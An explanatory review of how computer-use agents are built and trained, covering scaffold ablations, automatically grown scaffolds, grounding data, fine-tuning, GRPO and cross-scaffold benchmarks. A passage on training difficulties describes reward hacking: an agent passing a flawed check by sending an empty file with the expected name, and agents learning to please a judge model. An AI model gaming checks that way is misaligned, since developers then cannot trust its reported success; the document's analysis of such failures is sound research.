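Using all five components was never clearly the best choice, and the best combination depended on the model and the task. The first column averages ten runs, and its difference between tools alone and all five components is statistically significant. The other two columns come from single runs of 100 questions, so they are less certain. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, the tested combinations all scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so the extra components made little difference.

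Liu also calculated each component's Shapley value, the average change in score from adding it across all possible orders of adding the five. On HotpotQA with the 8B model, tools raised the score by 0.177 on average and planning lowered it by 0.029. The figure for tools is probably too high because the tool block also contained the command for submitting an answer, so agents without the block had no proper way to finish.

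The evidence for "interference" between particular components is mixed. A statistical model that added a fixed effect for each component explained 92% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores. Including interactions between pairs made its predictions worse on combinations it had not seen. Much of the loss therefore came from components, such as planning, that lowered the small model's score in most combinations.

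Liu nevertheless warns developers against adding components one at a time, claiming that adding any single component to tools lowered accuracy on GSM8K. But the study's own results show that adding reflection to tools raised accuracy from 22% to 33%, and that also adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%.

The agents in this study took at most four steps, which left them little to plan or remember, so the ranking may not apply to long computer tasks. The Agent S3 experiment is more relevant to those tasks, and in it, a planner could also make results worse.

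### Improving the scaffold while the model stays fixed

Developers can have software improve the scaffold instead of choosing its components by hand. They can also train the model and scaffold together, but the following methods leave the model's weights unchanged.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini. The questions were about what characters in a story believe or want, and did not involve operating a computer. Each stronger model worked inside a coding assistant, tested its ideas on 195 labelled questions, and revised its code. Qian and colleagues then evaluated the finished scaffold on a test set of 3,900 questions.

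GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.49 on its own and averaged 0.76 across 57 runs with these scaffolds. The best scaffold, written by GPT-5.5, raised its score to 0.91, and one that people had designed for such questions raised it to 0.94. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.62 without a scaffold. The scaffold didn't always have to come from a stronger model to help, since GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.68 with scaffolds it had written itself.

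Much of the gain came from having code do work the model would otherwise do. Every scaffold enforced the answer format, and about half included a program that solved some questions without the model's reasoning. On one of the four tests, the best scaffolds scored 100%, largely because the questions often revealed whether a character had seen a change. Scaffolds that depend on such clues are narrow. A scaffold can also hinder a model that doesn't need it. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved from 0.76 to 0.87 overall, but its scores fell slightly on the two tests where it was already strongest.

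*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that at first could call a model and some tools but contained no strategy, not even the ReAct loop. The system ran it on 200 training tasks and recorded its failures and which functions had run in each. A language model then repaired several failures together, but it could edit only those functions and add a few new ones. If the changes lowered success on a separate set of 50 tasks, the system restored an earlier version.

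The final test used another 50 tasks. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran the same models in an ordinary tool-calling loop. On WebArena-Verified, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, the results were:

| Model | Tool-calling loop | Grown scaffold | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 30.0% | 45.3% | 26.3 → 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.7% | 44.7% | 22.3 → 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% | 45.3% | 37.8 → 5.4 |

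The almost equal scores suggest that performance depended mostly on the scaffold, which has specialised code for shopping, Reddit and map tasks. The margins of error are wide, at about 13 percentage points for the grown scaffold. The two smaller models still clearly improved, but the largest model's improvement could be partly chance. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult research questions, the scaffold helped two of the models and made almost no difference to the third.

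Across both benchmarks, the cost of running the agents fell by 74% to 99%, not counting the cost of growing the scaffold. With gpt-oss-120b on WebArena-Verified, 50 tasks cost $0.10 instead of $2.72, a saving of about five cents per task. If growing the scaffold had cost $100, recovering that money would take roughly 1,900 tasks.

In a shorter experiment on BrowseComp-Plus, the full method reached 36% success. This fell to 18% when the optimiser could edit any part of the program, and to 22% without the test that could reject harmful changes. Li and colleagues ran each version only once.

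A scaffold can also learn when to use the components it already has. Yi and Song (2026), in *HarnessMDP*, trained a small controller that chooses among seven operations: observe, retrieve, call a tool, draft, check, revise and submit. The language model still carries out each operation. Training uses only recorded rollouts, and gives rollout $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \exp\left(\frac{G_i - \bar{G}_{x_i}}{\beta}\right)$$

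where $G_i$ is its final score, $\bar{G}_{x_i}$ is the average score of all recorded rollouts on the same task, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training favours better ones. The controller learns to imitate the choices in the rollouts with high weights. It needs no new practice, but it can't discover a strategy that is missing from the recordings.

Average scores rose by 18.2 points on customer-service tasks, 13.2 on database tasks and 10.0 on coding. They rose by less than three points in two other settings and fell slightly in three. Each test used only 20 new tasks. Instead of the benchmarks' official scoring, Yi and Song used their own rubrics, which had also supplied the training rewards. The coding rubric gave credit for testing and checking, so part of the coding gain may just reflect the controller doing these more often.

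It isn't clear why the customer-service score rose so much. The controller checked its work in only 17% of those rollouts, and forcing the agent to check every time raised the score by just 0.1 points. Imitating all the recorded rollouts equally raised it by 8.2 points, so much of the improvement may have come from the variety of strategies in the recordings.

A learned controller may not be worth using when a developer has few tasks for it to learn from. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026) tested controllers that adjusted an agent's prompt, tools, memory, planning, checks and budget, and kept learning while the agent worked. On 120 tasks in three domains, they did no better than a fixed prompt optimised with DSPy, a program that improves prompts automatically. A follow-up with 5 to 12 times as much experience suggested that the controllers mainly needed more practice, because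 they had so many combinations of settings to try.

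## How is a language model trained end to end to use a computer?

Developers can train the model to do more of the work itself instead of building a better scaffold around a fixed model. In most published recipes, they start with an existing model that reads text and images, train it on grounding, and then apply the usual supervised fine-tuning and RL. Some projects merge two of these stages or leave one out.

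The first stage mostly involves choosing a model. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built Microsoft's browser agents on Qwen3.5, an open model that accepts images, because its existing grounding and reasoning gave the agents a better start than a text-only model would have.

### Learning where to click

Grounding data pairs a screenshot and a description with the correct location on the screen. Programs can extract millions of these pairs from web pages, but many are wrong. *OmegaUse* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 1.66 million examples from six public datasets for an agent at Baidu and found serious errors in nearly 40%. For instance, a location taken from a page's HTML may be slightly to one side of the button the browser draws. The team cut the pool to 300,000 examples, corrected locations and vague descriptions by hand, and kept 111,000.

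The grounding model first learned by imitation to output the corners of a box around the target. RL then rewarded answers that had the right format and placed the centre of the predicted box inside the true box. The model found the right element 96.3% of the time on ScreenSpot-V2, which covers ordinary phone, web and desktop interfaces, but only 55.5% of the time on ScreenSpot-Pro, which is full of the tiny icons found in professional software.

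Awadallah and colleagues mixed 170,000 grounding examples in with their demonstrations instead of using a separate grounding stage. Examples like "increase the quantity by one", where the model first writes that it needs the plus icon and then gives the coordinates, helped more on whole tasks than examples like "click on plus". This makes sense, since users rarely tell an agent which button to press.

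### Copying demonstrations

A demonstration records the screens, thoughts and actions of a complete attempt. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid g, h_t)$$

where $g$ is the goal, $h_t$ is what the agent has seen and done before step $t$, and $y_t$ is the thought and action in the demonstration at that step. In the budget task, $y_t$ might be "I'll search for the budget", followed by the shortcut that opens the search box. Training makes those tokens more likely in that situation.

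Recording people is slow and expensive, so developers often have a stronger model produce the demonstrations. For Fara-1.5, an agent built on GPT-5.4 attempted each task, and other models checked whether it had succeeded, had avoided wasting steps, and had asked the user before doing anything irreversible that the user hadn't already approved. Only attempts that passed all three checks went into the training data.

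A live website is a bad place for a model to practise buying things or sending messages, so Awadallah and colleagues built six imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace, each with a working database that they could reset after every attempt. A coding assistant wrote the sites from recordings of people using similar ones, usually with three to five rounds of human corrections.

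Researchers copied four websites, including GitHub and Apple's, and trained a model on attempts at tasks in the copies to test whether this practice helps on the real sites. The model completed 83.4% of tasks on the real sites, compared with 73.4% for a model trained on a little data from unrelated sites. Some of that gain could come simply from having more training data.

*OmegaUse* describes a cheaper way to get demonstrations, by recording the actions first and writing the instruction afterwards. A program clicks its way through an app and records every screen, action and resulting screen. It joins these into a map, merges screens that show the same page, and picks a path through the map. A language model then writes an instruction that the path would carry out, such as "modify notification permissions". Every task is feasible because the program has already done it, though the instructions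 may not be ones people would give. This method, public recordings and attempts by a strong model together produced about 260,000 training examples. Professional annotators recorded further demonstrations, and two inspectors reviewed each one.

Fara-1.5's training ends with supervised fine-tuning. Its largest version, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded on 72.3% of Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on popular live websites. The GPT-5.4 agent that produced the training demonstrations scored 83.4%, which Awadallah and colleagues treat as an approximate upper limit for a model trained to copy that agent.

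### Practising on whole tasks

A model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) can in principle outperform its teacher, because it learns from the results of its own attempts. RL requires a supply of tasks, a safe place to attempt them, and a way to check the results.

*OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that provides all three. For desktop tasks, a group of agents proposes instructions based on real uses of desktop software and removes duplicates. The agents then build an environment with the necessary files and write a script that checks the final state. Another model attempts the task, and the agents fix any defects the attempt exposes.

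Each attempt runs in its own container (an isolated environment, lighter than a virtual machine) on a cloud service, with a virtual display for the agent to click on. The model runs elsewhere, on graphics processors. A program passes screenshots to the model and actions back to the container, and keeps a copy of both. When the attempt ends, the check supplies the reward and the stored exchanges become training data. For tasks on live websites, where no script can inspect the site's database, GPT-4.1 judges whether the agent succeeded.

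The agent started from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate 795 successful desktop attempts and 1,496 successful browser attempts by Kimi-K2.5, a much larger model. It then trained with reinforcement learning on 252 desktop tasks and 900 browser tasks.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

The RL algorithm in that system is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If rollout $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

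$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

Suppose the agent attempts the budget task eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is $2/8 = 0.25$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx -0.58$. The update makes every token the model wrote in the successful rollouts more likely, and every token it wrote in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

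| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure.

GRPO is close to the basic RL method that gave the early keyboard-and-mouse agents no signal to learn from. It differs mainly in dividing by $\sigma_r$. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect from each point in a rollout. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need that network. Developers often add a limit on how far one update can change the policy, and a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open model from NVIDIA, most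 RL stages use neither. The model is updated once on each batch of rollouts and then generates new ones.

Because identical results give no signal, GRPO depends heavily on what the earlier stages have taught the model. If the model completes a task with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

This is about 8% when $p$ is 1%, 57% when $p$ is 10%, and 99% when $p$ is 50%. So fine-tuning that raises the success rate on a hard task from 1% to 10% makes about seven times as many groups useful.

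Larger groups also help. For software repair, the NVIDIA team used 64 rollouts per task. At a 1% success rate, a group of that size contains both successes and failures 47% of the time. The team also had an earlier version of the model attempt each task 16 times beforehand, and removed the tasks it always solved and 90% of those it never solved, so most of the training was on tasks the model could already solve some of the time.

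### What RL added for screen-based agents

OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, from January 2025, was one of the first widely known computer-use agents. It powered Operator, a product that used a web browser for the user. OpenAI said the model combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning trained through RL. *Fara-1.5* lists Operator at 58.3% on Online-Mind2Web, but OpenAI did not publish a score for the same model before RL, so outsiders can't tell how much RL contributed.

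The first UI-TARS models, from ByteDance, combined perception, reasoning and action in one network. The 72-billion-parameter version completed 46.6% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a test on live phone apps, and the later UI-TARS-1.5 completed 64.2%. Zhang and colleagues at Baidu, who collected these scores, classify the earlier models as trained with supervised fine-tuning and the 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS-1.5 as trained with RL. The two versions may differ in other ways, so the 18-point rise may not be due to RL alone. UI-TARS-2 emphasized RL over many turns more, so the agent could learn to recover from its own mistakes. *OS-Helix* (2026), a paper on agents that combine clicking with code, cites ComputerRL by Lai, Liu and colleagues, which uses online RL, in which the agent keeps generating new attempts during training.

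OpenCUA relied on supervised fine-tuning and released its data as well as its models. Its version with 32 billion parameters scored 34.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised edition of OSWorld. This is about what Yu and colleagues got from a model a quarter of the size after fine-tuning, before any RL. They tested their model after each stage, which makes their comparison more informative:

| Success rate | OSWorld-Verified | Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager |
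|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.4% | 38.7% | 49.2% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 34.4% | 57.4% | 61.5% |
| After RL | 37.7% | 63.0% | 72.3% |

Imitation helped more than RL on all three benchmarks. The 3.3-point gain from RL on OSWorld-Verified is about 12 tasks, which could be partly chance. The gain on WebVoyager, another set of tasks on live websites, is much larger. But GPT-4.1 assigned the rewards in training and the closely related GPT-4o scored the test, so the agent may have learned in part to produce results that these models score highly.

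The same team also trained an agent for everyday jobs with text-based tools, such as reading email or updating a support ticket. RL raised the share of tasks the agent solved in all three attempts from 21.7% to 31.7%. The share it solved at least once in three attempts rose much less, from 52.1% to 55.9%, so RL mostly made existing abilities more reliable. After RL, the agent more often checked its work by reading back what it had written. It also recovered from failed commands more often, but recovery was still its weakest skill. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that recovery accounted for much of the gain in their agents.

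OmegaUse also used GRPO with groups of eight, but it rewarded single steps instead of whole tasks. For each step of an expert's demonstration, the model proposed an action and earned credit for choosing the right type of action, clicking close enough to the expert's position, or typing similar text. Developers can train a model this way from recordings, without running virtual machines. However, the model never encounters the consequences of its own mistakes, and it loses credit for a valid action that differs from the expert's.

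Single-step scores are also hard to interpret. OmegaUse matched the reference at 74.2% of steps on a test of Chinese phone apps, where tasks average seven steps. If every step had to match and steps were independent, it would complete about 12% of those tasks ($0.742^7 \approx 0.12$). Yet it completed 55.7% of tasks on AndroidWorld. The tasks differ, but another likely reason is that an agent in a live app can take a different route or correct a mistake. Zhang and colleagues report only the finished model's scores, so the effect of this kind of RL is unclear.

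### Coding and terminal agents

RL is easier to set up in a terminal because commands run quickly and programs can check the resulting files. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) generated 3,255 tasks without human annotation. A language model wrote each task along with hidden details of the correct result, then built a container and wrote tests for the final state. The tests had to fail in the container's initial state, since otherwise an agent could earn the reward by doing nothing. OpenAI's o3 then attempted each task 16 times, and the team discarded the tasks it never solved, about half of the total.

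The agents ran in a thin scaffold for up to 16 turns per attempt and earned a reward of 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. Gandhi and colleagues used PPO instead of GRPO.

| Starting model | New generated tasks, before → after RL | Terminal-Bench 2.0, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on terminal demonstrations | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

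The gains on new tasks from the same generator are too large to be chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which people designed, the gains shrink to between one and five tasks. An agent that has learned to handle log files and archives still lacks the specialist knowledge, such as cryptanalysis, that some of those tasks require.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on demonstrations gives RL a better starting point, because the fine-tuned model gained the most on Terminal-Bench. But that model is also newer and larger than the other two. On the generated tasks, Qwen2.5-7B gained far more than the fine-tuned model, partly because it had more room to improve. To isolate the effect of the demonstrations, the team would have had to train the same Qwen3 model with and without them.

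NVIDIA applied RL to software repair in two ways when training Nemotron-Cascade 2. In the simpler one, the model wrote a fix in a single reply rather than acting as an agent. It received a bug report with either the relevant files or five files that a search had picked out. Most of these problems had no environment in which to run the code, so another language model graded the fix.

This training raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.9% to 44.3% in a similar scaffold without an agent loop. In OpenHands, a scaffold in which the model searches the code, edits files and runs tests, the score rose from 49.8% to 50.8%. The NVIDIA team takes this as evidence that better repair skills carry over to agents, since an agent that has found the bug still has to write a correct fix. A one-point gain is weak evidence, but it agrees with an earlier result from the same project. There, adding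 repair examples without an agent loop to the supervised fine-tuning data also raised the OpenHands score by one point, from 48.9% to 49.9%.

The second method applied RL inside OpenHands. The agent had up to 200 turns to fix a bug in a real code repository, and its reward depended on whether the code compiled and passed the tests. Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA don't report separate before-and-after scores for this stage. The finished model scored 50.2% in OpenHands, slightly less than the 50.8% after RL without an agent loop, so the published figures don't show a gain. They list stronger agentic RL as future work.

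### What makes this training hard

Environments are slow and sometimes break. In OpenForgeRL, a batch consists of eight attempts at each of eight tasks. If each attempt had a 2% chance of hanging, 73% of batches would contain at least one that never finished, leaving the graphics processors idle. Yu and colleagues stop any attempt that exceeds a time limit and discard it, along with attempts that crash. Otherwise, a network failure could lead the model to unlearn correct steps. But an agent that runs out of time because it keeps repeating the same clicks may also go unpenalized.

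Long rollouts take more compute, so developers often train agents on shorter rollouts than they test them on. Gandhi and colleagues allowed 16 turns in training and 64 on Terminal-Bench. Their best agent got stuck repeating the same commands in 39% of the tasks it never solved and ran out of turns in 26%, with some overlap.

Another difficulty is working out which steps deserve credit. GRPO normally gives every step in a rollout the same advantage, including wrong clicks in a successful attempt. Suppose that the agent opens the right budget file in four of eight attempts, and that two of those four fail later because it forgets the attachment. The other four attempts open the wrong file and fail. The average advantage for opening the right file is

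$$\frac{2 \times 1.73 - 2 \times 0.58}{4} \approx +0.58$$

and for opening the wrong file it is −0.58. The signal is correct on average, but the agent loses some credit for opening the right file because of a mistake it made twenty steps later. On longer tasks, it takes many more rollouts for such errors to average out.

Developers can get a denser signal by having a better model score every token. In another stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2's training, the advantage of token $y_t$ was

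$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the text so far and the teacher is an earlier version of the same model that did especially well in one area. The student learns to favour tokens that the teacher considers more likely than it does. On a set of hard chat prompts, this method reached a score of 85.5 after 52 training steps, while RL from a model's judgements reached 80.7 after 160. The comparison didn't involve computer use, and the method only works if a suitable teacher exists.

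Checkers also make mistakes, which matter most on difficult tasks. Suppose a checker recognises every real success but also accepts 5% of failures. If the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, about 13% of the rewards go to failed attempts. If it succeeds only 5% of the time, almost half do. Awadallah and colleagues prefer their imitation websites to live ones partly because comparing the database before and after an attempt gave them more accurate labels than having a model judge the screenshots.

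RL makes a flaw in the checker worse, because the agent can learn to exploit it. If the check for the budget task looks only for a sent message with an attachment called "budget-final.xlsx", an agent could pass by sending an empty file with that name. If one rollout in eight found this trick and the others failed, it would get an advantage of +2.65, and the trick would become more common. The database check for Fara-1.5 guards against some shortcuts by requiring that the intended change was made and nothing else changed. For competitive programming, NVIDIA gave no partial credit to avoid this kind of exploitation, but that makes rewards sparser and doesn't help if the tests are incomplete.

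### What the laboratories do not disclose

These published experiments are small compared with the commercial systems they try to match. Yu and colleagues trained a model on 252 desktop tasks, and it scored 37.7% on OSWorld-Verified, while GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score between 72% and 77%. The companies behind those models publish final scores, but generally not how many tasks they used for RL, how they checked the results, how much computation RL took, or how the same model scored before RL. So outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from RL and how much from larger models or better demonstrations.

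This also makes the results for open models harder to interpret. Fara-1.5 learned from GPT-5.4's attempts, so some of its skill comes from training that OpenAI hasn't described in detail.

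## How much of the result comes from the scaffold when the model is fixed?

OSWorld scores have risen sharply since 2024, when the best agent that Xie and colleagues tested completed about 12% of the tasks. By June 2026, several models scored above 80% on OSWorld-Verified. R&D World (2026) lists 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. These are the companies' own figures, from Anthropic's system cards and OpenAI's launch materials. When OSWorld 2.0 was released in June 2026 with much longer tasks, the best agent fully completed only 20.6% of them.

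Developers changed both their models and their scaffolds during those two years, so the rise doesn't show how much either contributed. Scaffolds clearly contributed something, since GPT-5 scored almost 14 points higher with Agent S3 than with Agent S2.

### Why a leaderboard can't separate the two causes

Let $Y(m, s)$ be the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$. If one entry on a leaderboard uses model $m_1$ in scaffold $s_1$, and a better one uses $m_2$ in $s_2$, the difference between them is

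$$Y(m_2, s_2) - Y(m_1, s_1) = \big[Y(m_2, s_1) - Y(m_1, s_1)\big] + \big[Y(m_2, s_2) - Y(m_2, s_1)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of changing the model, and the second is the effect of changing the scaffold. Calculating either requires $Y(m_2, s_1)$, the new model's score in the old scaffold, which leaderboards usually don't include.

Company announcements have the same problem. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents rewrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a computer-checkable form in 30 hours, while an earlier research version of Claude took 11 days. Unless the earlier version also worked in a team of 1,000, the comparison changes the scaffold as well as the model. In the scores R&D World collected, Claude Mythos 5 reaches 88.0% on BrowseComp as a single agent and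 93.3% as a group of agents, so a table with only one of these scores would not show the scaffold's effect of about five points.

### One set of Mac tasks, three scaffolds

To measure the missing scores, researchers have to run every model in every scaffold. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight models on 676 macOS tasks (169 basic tasks in four variants each). Scripts check the final state of the computer, and each attempt is limited to 50 steps.

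In the simplest scaffold, the model sees screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. The second is Agent S3. The third, OpenClaw, runs on the Mac itself and adds a command line, AppleScript (Apple's language for controlling applications) and a library of "skills", ready-made instructions for particular jobs. The table shows the share of tasks that five of the models solved on the first attempt.

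| Model | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Agent S3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.2% | 54.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 21.3% | 37.4% | 33.7% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 6.4% | 13.5% | 0.0% |

Claude scored 34.5 points higher in OpenClaw than in the simplest scaffold, while GPT-5.4 scored only 2.3 points higher. GPT-5.4 is well ahead of Claude with screen and mouse alone but well behind it in OpenClaw. InternVL3.5-14B couldn't write its requests in the format OpenClaw requires, so it solved no tasks there.

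With these numbers, the formula above gives two different answers. Claude in OpenClaw scores 15.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 with screen and mouse. If the model changes first, switching to Claude lowers the score by 19.2 points and OpenClaw then adds 34.5. If the scaffold changes first, OpenClaw adds 2.3 points and switching to Claude adds another 13.0. Both calculations are correct, so the scaffold's share of the result can't be given as a single percentage, because the value of a scaffold depends on which model runs inside it.

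Claude's large gain probably has a lot to do with how many steps it needed. It averaged 27.1 steps per task with screen and mouse and 8.6 in OpenClaw, where one command can replace a long series of clicks. GPT-5.4 already needed only 13.2 steps in the simplest scaffold. It may have gained so little partly because an agent with just a mouse and keyboard can still open the Mac's Terminal and type commands.

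Fu and colleagues wanted to know whether OpenClaw's advantage came from its skills or from the rest of its design. They separated the tasks that a skill covered from those that none did, and left out unclear cases.

| Tasks and model | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Agent S3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by a skill, Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.9% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| Not covered, Claude Opus 4.6 | 16.2% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
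| Covered by a skill, GPT-5.4 | 67.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| Not covered, GPT-5.4 | 45.6% | 41.9% | 33.8% |

They conclude that OpenClaw's lead comes mainly from its skills. The comparison with Agent S3 seems to support this, since OpenClaw is ahead by about five points with either model on tasks that have a skill, and behind on tasks that don't. GPT-5.4's small overall gain also makes sense, because OpenClaw raised its score by about 10 points on tasks with a skill and lowered it by about 12 on the others.

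But the conclusion doesn't hold for Claude's gain over the simplest scaffold. OpenClaw added 33.5 points on covered tasks and 29.4 on uncovered ones, so most of that gain must come from something else, probably the command line and AppleScript. Fu and colleagues also report that, without skills, OpenClaw did worse than the simplest scaffold for five of the eight models. Two of those five were InternVL models that couldn't use OpenClaw at all, and for two others the difference was under three points.

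The two groups of tasks also differ in difficulty. Using only the screen and mouse, without skills, Claude solved 55.9% of one group and 16.2% of the other. Running OpenClaw on the same tasks with its skills deleted would be a better test of their effect.

Agent S3 has no skills, yet it raised Claude's score on uncovered tasks from 16.2% to 48.8%. Fu and colleagues attribute the gain to collaboration between several agents. But Agent S3 also has a coding subagent, so access to code could explain much of the gain too.

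### Machine-learning engineering: from a chat to a team of agents

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, looked for the point at which a better scaffold stops helping. They tested agents on about 30 of the competitions in MLE-bench. Every agent had the same hardware, including a single A100 graphics processor, and they kept the model and time limit fixed within each comparison. Most of the experiments used GLM 5.2, an open model.

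Brilliantov and colleagues first varied the model's access to the computer. In the "chat" version, the scaffold describes the data, and the model replies with a complete program. The scaffold runs the program and, if it crashes, sends the error back so the model can try again. In the coding version, the model works in a session where it can read files, run commands, inspect the data and debug its own program. Each version had six hours to produce one submission. Switching from chat to the coding session made by far the largest difference in the study. GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, another strong open model, improved dramatically, and the much smaller Gemma 4 31B also improved. They show this comparison as a graph, so the exact size of the difference is hard to state.

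Next they added search. For 24 hours, the scaffold ran one coding session after another and used a fixed rule to choose which earlier solution the next session should improve. The most elaborate rule, UCB1, balances good solutions against neglected ones. It gives each solution $n$ the score

$$R(n) = \frac{\sigma(n)}{V-1} + 0.75\sqrt{\frac{\ln (V+1)}{C(n)+1}}$$

where $V$ is the number of solutions so far and $C(n)$ is the number of times the agent has already revised solution $n$. $\sigma(n)$ is the rank of the best result that $n$ or any of its revisions has reached, counting the worst as 0. Suppose there are ten solutions. The top-ranked one, revised three times already, scores $1 + 0.58 = 1.58$. One ranked fifth from the bottom, which the agent has never revised, scores $0.44 + 1.16 = 1.60$, so the next session works on that one.

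The choice of rule hardly mattered. The largest difference between any two rules was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

Brilliantov and colleagues then removed the search and let one session run for the full 24 hours. They call this agent Malena. When the model stops early, the scaffold prompts it to continue. Malena has small tools for registering submissions, checking the time and hardware, and running jobs in the background, but the model decides what to try next.

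| How the agent used the 24 hours | Average percentile | Malena's lead in medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sessions, best submission kept | 64.2 | 11.9 points |
| Always revise the latest solution | 64.7 | 7.7 points |
| Always revise the best solution | 66.2 | 6.6 points |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 6.6 points |
| One continuous session (Malena) | 69.3 | – |

All four leads in medal rate are statistically significant, though two only barely. The single session seems to have won by choosing better among its solutions. An agent can't see the hidden test answers, so it picks a submission by testing each candidate on data it has set aside. If the agents had always picked the candidate that did best on the hidden test, the separate sessions would have averaged 71.0 and Malena 71.2. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that a single session chooses better because it tests all its candidates on the same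 data, which makes their scores comparable, while separate sessions each set aside different data.

Adding more agents didn't help. On 14 of the harder competitions, Malena won a medal in 55.7% of runs. Encouraging it to hand work to subagents gave 45.2%, and running three copies at once gave 52.4%, but neither difference is significant. When the three copies could also message one another, the rate fell to 33.3%, a significant drop. The three copies shared one machine, however, so the experiment doesn't show how well they could do with a machine each.

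Some of the study's results are more favourable to scaffolding than its summary, which is that nothing beyond the coding session brought a significant improvement. Removing the time-and-hardware tool and the background jobs lowered Malena's medal rate from 59.4% to 50.6%, so even its few tools helped. For single six-hour sessions, adding six aids together, such as time reminders and a search for existing models, raised the medal rate from 36.8% to 41.8%. Both changes are statistically significant.

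### Malena against published scaffolds

Brilliantov and colleagues then compared Malena with four open-source scaffolds for machine-learning engineering, with 24 hours per run. MLEvolve searches a tree of programs and calls the model as a chat. AiScientist lets one main agent plan the work and call subagents. Arbor keeps a tree of ideas and tests each idea in its own copy of the project. ScienceFlow runs several workers from a written specification. The table gives the share of runs that won a medal.

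| Model | Malena | Arbor | AiScientist | MLEvolve | ScienceFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 50.0% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 62.5% | 45.8% | 47.1% | 39.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.4% | 50.0% | 45.6% | 26.7% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.8% | – | 20.0% | 22.2% | – |

The study includes 17 scaffold-model pairings. Four of these use Malena, which leaves 13 to compare it with. Malena's medal rate was significantly higher in seven of those comparisons and significantly lower in none.

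With Gemma 4 31B, the weakest of the four models, MLEvolve finished 10.5 percentile points higher than Malena on average. That difference is significant, although the difference in medals is not. Brilliantov and colleagues read this as a sign that weaker models still need a human-written workflow. The evidence comes from only one weak model, and its context window is also smaller, so a 24-hour session may have lost details that a series of short calls didn't need.

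With DeepSeek V4 Flash, Arbor won medals in a larger share of its runs than Malena, by 5.6 percentage points, and the confidence interval allows for a lead of up to 13 points. The claim that Malena matched or beat every scaffold with the stronger models is therefore a little too strong. The intervals also cover only the random variation from repeating these competitions, so a different set of competitions could rank the scaffolds differently.

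Elaborate scaffolds rarely beat the simple one in this study, but a badly matched scaffold could cut a strong model's medal rate by more than half. With GLM 5.2, the medal rate ranged from 24.4% to 62.5% depending on the scaffold. That 38-point range is almost as large as the 45-point gap between Gemma and GLM 5.2 inside Malena.

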